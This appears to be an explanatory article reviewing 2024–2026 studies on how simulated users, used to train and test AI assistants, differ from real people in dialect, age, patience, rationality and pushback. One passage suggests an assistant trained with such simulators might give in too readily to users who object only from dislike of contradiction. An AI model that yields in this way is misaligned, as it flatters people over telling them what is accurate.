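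This contrasts with the study by Suh and colleagues, where basic role-play failed, perhaps because the simulated users had different tasks. A role-playing model can probably describe a picture much as a person would, but has more trouble imitating someone who is revising a story and changing their mind. The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas people often don't know exactly what they want. The photograph study compared the trained assistant only with its untrained version, so a fine-tuned simulator might have worked even better.

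Pranav M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with impatient simulated users, who stopped answering after a random number of questions. With new impatient users, it recovered 66% of the missing details, while the assistant trained with patient users recovered 69%. The reward counted every detail equally, so the assistant may have had little reason to ask the most important questions first. The simulated users' patience also didn't depend on the questions, whereas the researchers suggest that real people stop once they feel they have said enough. That would explain why real people answered fewer questions from the better assistant.

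### Expecting people to be rational

A language model already has some assumptions about people before it trains with any simulated user. Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people prefer the certain $5.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first reported in 2024) compares several models' predictions with people's recorded choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the option worth more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

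Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated less with the rule (0.28) and matched people's choices less well. The assumption therefore depends partly on how the model reaches its answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may get this impression from their training text, because editors remove mistakes and faulty reasoning from books and articles. People also tend to interpret others' choices as rational. When the researchers asked what someone's choice revealed about their preferences, GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. An assistant that assumes people are rational can therefore seem to understand them while predicting their behaviour badly.

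Later studies mostly find a similar tendency, though they measure something slightly different. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering choose the option with the highest expected gain unless instructed otherwise, but these are the models' own choices, not predictions about people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models played the participants in business experiments, and their decisions were on average closer to the best ones than people's had been.

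But the models weren't more rational than people in every task. In one experiment, participants forecast a quantity that changed over time. When the changes were mostly noise, the best strategy was to ignore them, but people reacted strongly. The models reacted less, which made them more rational. When the changes were mostly lasting, people reacted slightly too little and the models reacted even less, so the models were further from the best forecast.

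Simulated users can pass such assumptions on to an assistant. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the choices as a person would, instead of predicting them, its answers still correlated with the rule at 0.90. An assistant trained with such simulated users might learn that people weigh their options carefully and reject a suggestion only for a good reason. It could then misread someone who rejects a suggestion because they are tired or skimmed the reply.

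## How simulated users differ from real ones

If simulated users shape what an assistant expects of people, designers need to know which people the simulations leave out. One way to find out is to replace the simulated users with real people, as two research groups did with τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays the customer.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set at an online retailer and 50 at an airline. In each task, a simulated customer has private instructions, such as to return an air purifier. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules, and look up or change records in a database. A program then marks the agent as passing only if the database matches the one correct result and the agent gave the customer any information the task required. Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that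 leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in its airline, retail and telecom versions, but those scores come from simulated customers.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, three for each of the 165 tasks. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

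To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, they averaged six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores come from counting features of the customer's messages, such as polite phrases. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores only 7 on this feature. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulators and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares how simulators and people rate the agent in a survey afterwards.

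The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, a more realistic target than 100.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information they give, and when | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
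| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Simulators were generally wordier and more polite than people, and they gave more information early. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode, and later wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o simulated the user, it explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns.

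Simulators also tended to go along with the agent's mistakes. When the agent found the wrong flight booking, one real user bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation. In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip.

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

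The human sample may itself leave out some difficult customers, such as people who were confused or gave up. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant seemed to play the role well and answer the survey carefully.

The index also mostly compares averages, so it can't show which people a simulator misses. A simulator could blend brief and wordy customers into one, as the clone did with clockwise and anticlockwise cooks, and still score 100 for short messages.

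### Dialect and age

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared groups of people. They first ran the retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions.

People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. The American participants were either white people who mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people.

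In the table, "mismatch" is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people at each level of difficulty.

| Age | Standard English: success | AAVE: success | Standard English: mismatch | AAVE: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
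| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The agent had succeeded in 50% of the same tasks with simulated customers, which is almost exactly its average with speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points higher than its average with AAVE speakers. A designer who tested only with the simulator would have estimated the agent's overall performance with Standard American English speakers fairly well but missed its problems with AAVE speakers.

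The difference between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 points. The AAVE group included only 22 people of that age, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain.

The study can't separate dialect from race, because all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard English speakers were white. Simple measures of style don't explain the gap, since the two groups wrote messages of almost the same length and used polite phrases about equally often. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25% with Standard English speakers. An index based on counting words and phrases could therefore miss differences between users that affect how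 well the agent performs.

*Lost in the Request* (2026) provides some evidence that language itself plays a part. It tested email agents on requests rewritten with the grammar of different varieties of English, and performance fell on all three benchmarks. Only the wording changed, so the writer's background can't explain the drop. However, the rewrites used dialect features at the documented upper limit of density, so this is a worst case.

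With users aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, though a study with about 40 people per country could easily miss a gap of a few points. The simulator matched all three groups less closely than it matched young American speakers of Standard English.

### Whether simulators make tasks easier

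Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators made the agent look better than it was with people. Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with the simulator, but in only 39.0% of the tasks it had completed with the simulator 60% of the time.

The result for the hardest tasks may partly reflect how the researchers chose them. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. So some of the tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have done better on them with any new customer, human or simulated.

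Luck of this kind doesn't explain the moderate tasks. The agent averaged 68% across all the retail tasks, so tasks at the 60% level were, if anything, probably a little easier than they looked. But there were only three moderate tasks, so this result could depend on their peculiarities.

On average, the two studies agree. The agent in the second study succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with Americans, about five percentage points less than with the simulator. But the size of the error depends on the simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's score on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

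Some of the gap may come from the test itself. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. For example, a customer might be happy with a solution that doesn't match the one result the program counts as correct.

The participants were also role-playing assigned tasks, so they could easily overlook a detail that a real customer would know. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Careless role-play could account for part of this difference. It explains the gap between dialects less convincingly, because both dialect groups had the same instructions.

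### What the studies imply for training

Neither study trained its agent with the simulators it tested, so GPT-4o's difficulties with AAVE speakers can't have come from this simulated population. The studies show which people such a population misses, but not how learning from it affects an agent. Researchers could test this by training copies of one assistant with different simulators, as Suh and colleagues did, and then comparing how well each copy serves speakers of different dialects.

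The earlier results on training populations suggest what to look for. If simulated customers nearly always supply their details at once, training does little to teach an agent how to help someone who can't find an order number. It also does little to teach the agent to check that a booking is right if simulated customers accept wrong ones.

### Customers with their own goals

A participant with an assigned task can't decide that they no longer want the product. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations with real customers, who could change their minds. The conversations came from 2,790 exchanges between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

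Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 higher for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25% of their messages, and simulated non-buyers in 13.5%.

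Chen concludes that simulators fail to represent people who lose interest, but part of the difference between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with a perfect simulator. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far, and one is about to leave while the other is about to ask for the price. A simulator given only the conversation will produce the same behavior for both, so it will seem too keen compared with the first customer and too reluctant compared with the second.

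However, this simulator overstated interest on average, which a perfect one wouldn't do. When Chen told it that it could be uninterested or impatient, the average error shrank to about a fifth of its original size, while the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Chen takes this as a sign that prompting doesn't solve the problem, but a simulator that was becoming more realistic could produce the same pattern.

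### Pushing back for the wrong reasons

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Four of the five simulators pushed back more often than people did, so newer simulators don't necessarily push back too little.

The main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, also pushed back in different situations than real users did. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Its pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that another model judged incorrect, Luna objected 58% of the time and real users 12%. In some of these conversations, Luna argued against the opinion it was supposed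 to hold.

An assistant trained with such users might give in too readily to real people, who also object because they dislike being contradicted. The problem varies between simulators. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much as people did, though they objected far more often overall. Huang relied entirely on language models to judge who was objecting and who was right, so the exact figures are less certain than the broad pattern.

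### Simulating a wider range of people

Asking a simulated user to behave more realistically can backfire. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of messages with polite phrases fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real users. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for real users, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

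Seshadri and colleagues asked their user simulator, GPT-4o, to be less polite. Its results moved closer to those of AAVE speakers and participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of Standard English speakers and Nigerians. They also gave the simulator a name and a home city in each country. This improved the match for India, made almost no difference for Nigeria and worsened the match for Kenya. With only 18 tasks, some of these changes may be due to chance.

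Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, tried a more precise way to vary temperament. They created eight kinds of customer, including an anxious inquirer, a frustrated complainer and a vague storyteller, and specified how often each should hedge, ask questions, use polite phrases and so on, instead of only describing the personality. A program that compared writing styles could tell the eight apart moderately well for most of the models tested when these rates were specified, but could barely do so with ordinary descriptions.

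The more distinct customers didn't always sound more natural, and the study didn't compare them with real customers. The eight types also describe attitudes rather than demographic groups, so they don't address the differences by age that Seshadri and colleagues found.

Dialect may be harder to add. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that models could recognise features of the dialect when asked to look for them. But when given a conversation in the dialect to continue, they mostly replied in mainstream English. A simulator that understands a dialect may therefore not speak it unless explicitly told to.

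Newer versions of the customer-service test vary the customer more. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated callers with diverse accents and background noise. *CAST* (2026) describes another version, τ-trait, which gives customers different personas and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. These versions can test whether an agent copes with more variety, but a designer still needs human data to know how common each kind of customer should be.

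*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) sorted real and simulated WildChat conversations into 500 groups by how the user behaved, then compared how often each group occurred. On its measure, which is zero when two distributions are identical, two sets of real users differed by about 0.02 in writing tasks and 0.03 in coding. The closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.41 in writing and 0.25 in coding.

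Most of the simulators behaved alike, so adding another often introduces few new kinds of user. Combining two that behaved differently brought the mix closer to real users than either alone. The best simulator for writing, UserLM-8B, had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat. It scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, which required it to play a customer with detailed instructions, so a simulator that suits one task may not suit another.

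Developers need to check their simulated users, but common checks can miss serious faults. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the successor to *τ-bench* for document-based tasks, found simulator errors that could make a task impossible in only 4 of 194 conversations. This shows that the simulated customers mostly followed their instructions, but it doesn't show whether they behaved like people.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as stopping too early, changing the goal or approving broken work. Evaluation methods from three earlier studies each detected only five or six of them. The researchers' own method detected all ten, though they had developed it in response to these gaps. They then used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions in 23 languages. The simulator that ranked agents best was not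 the one that behaved most like the original users.
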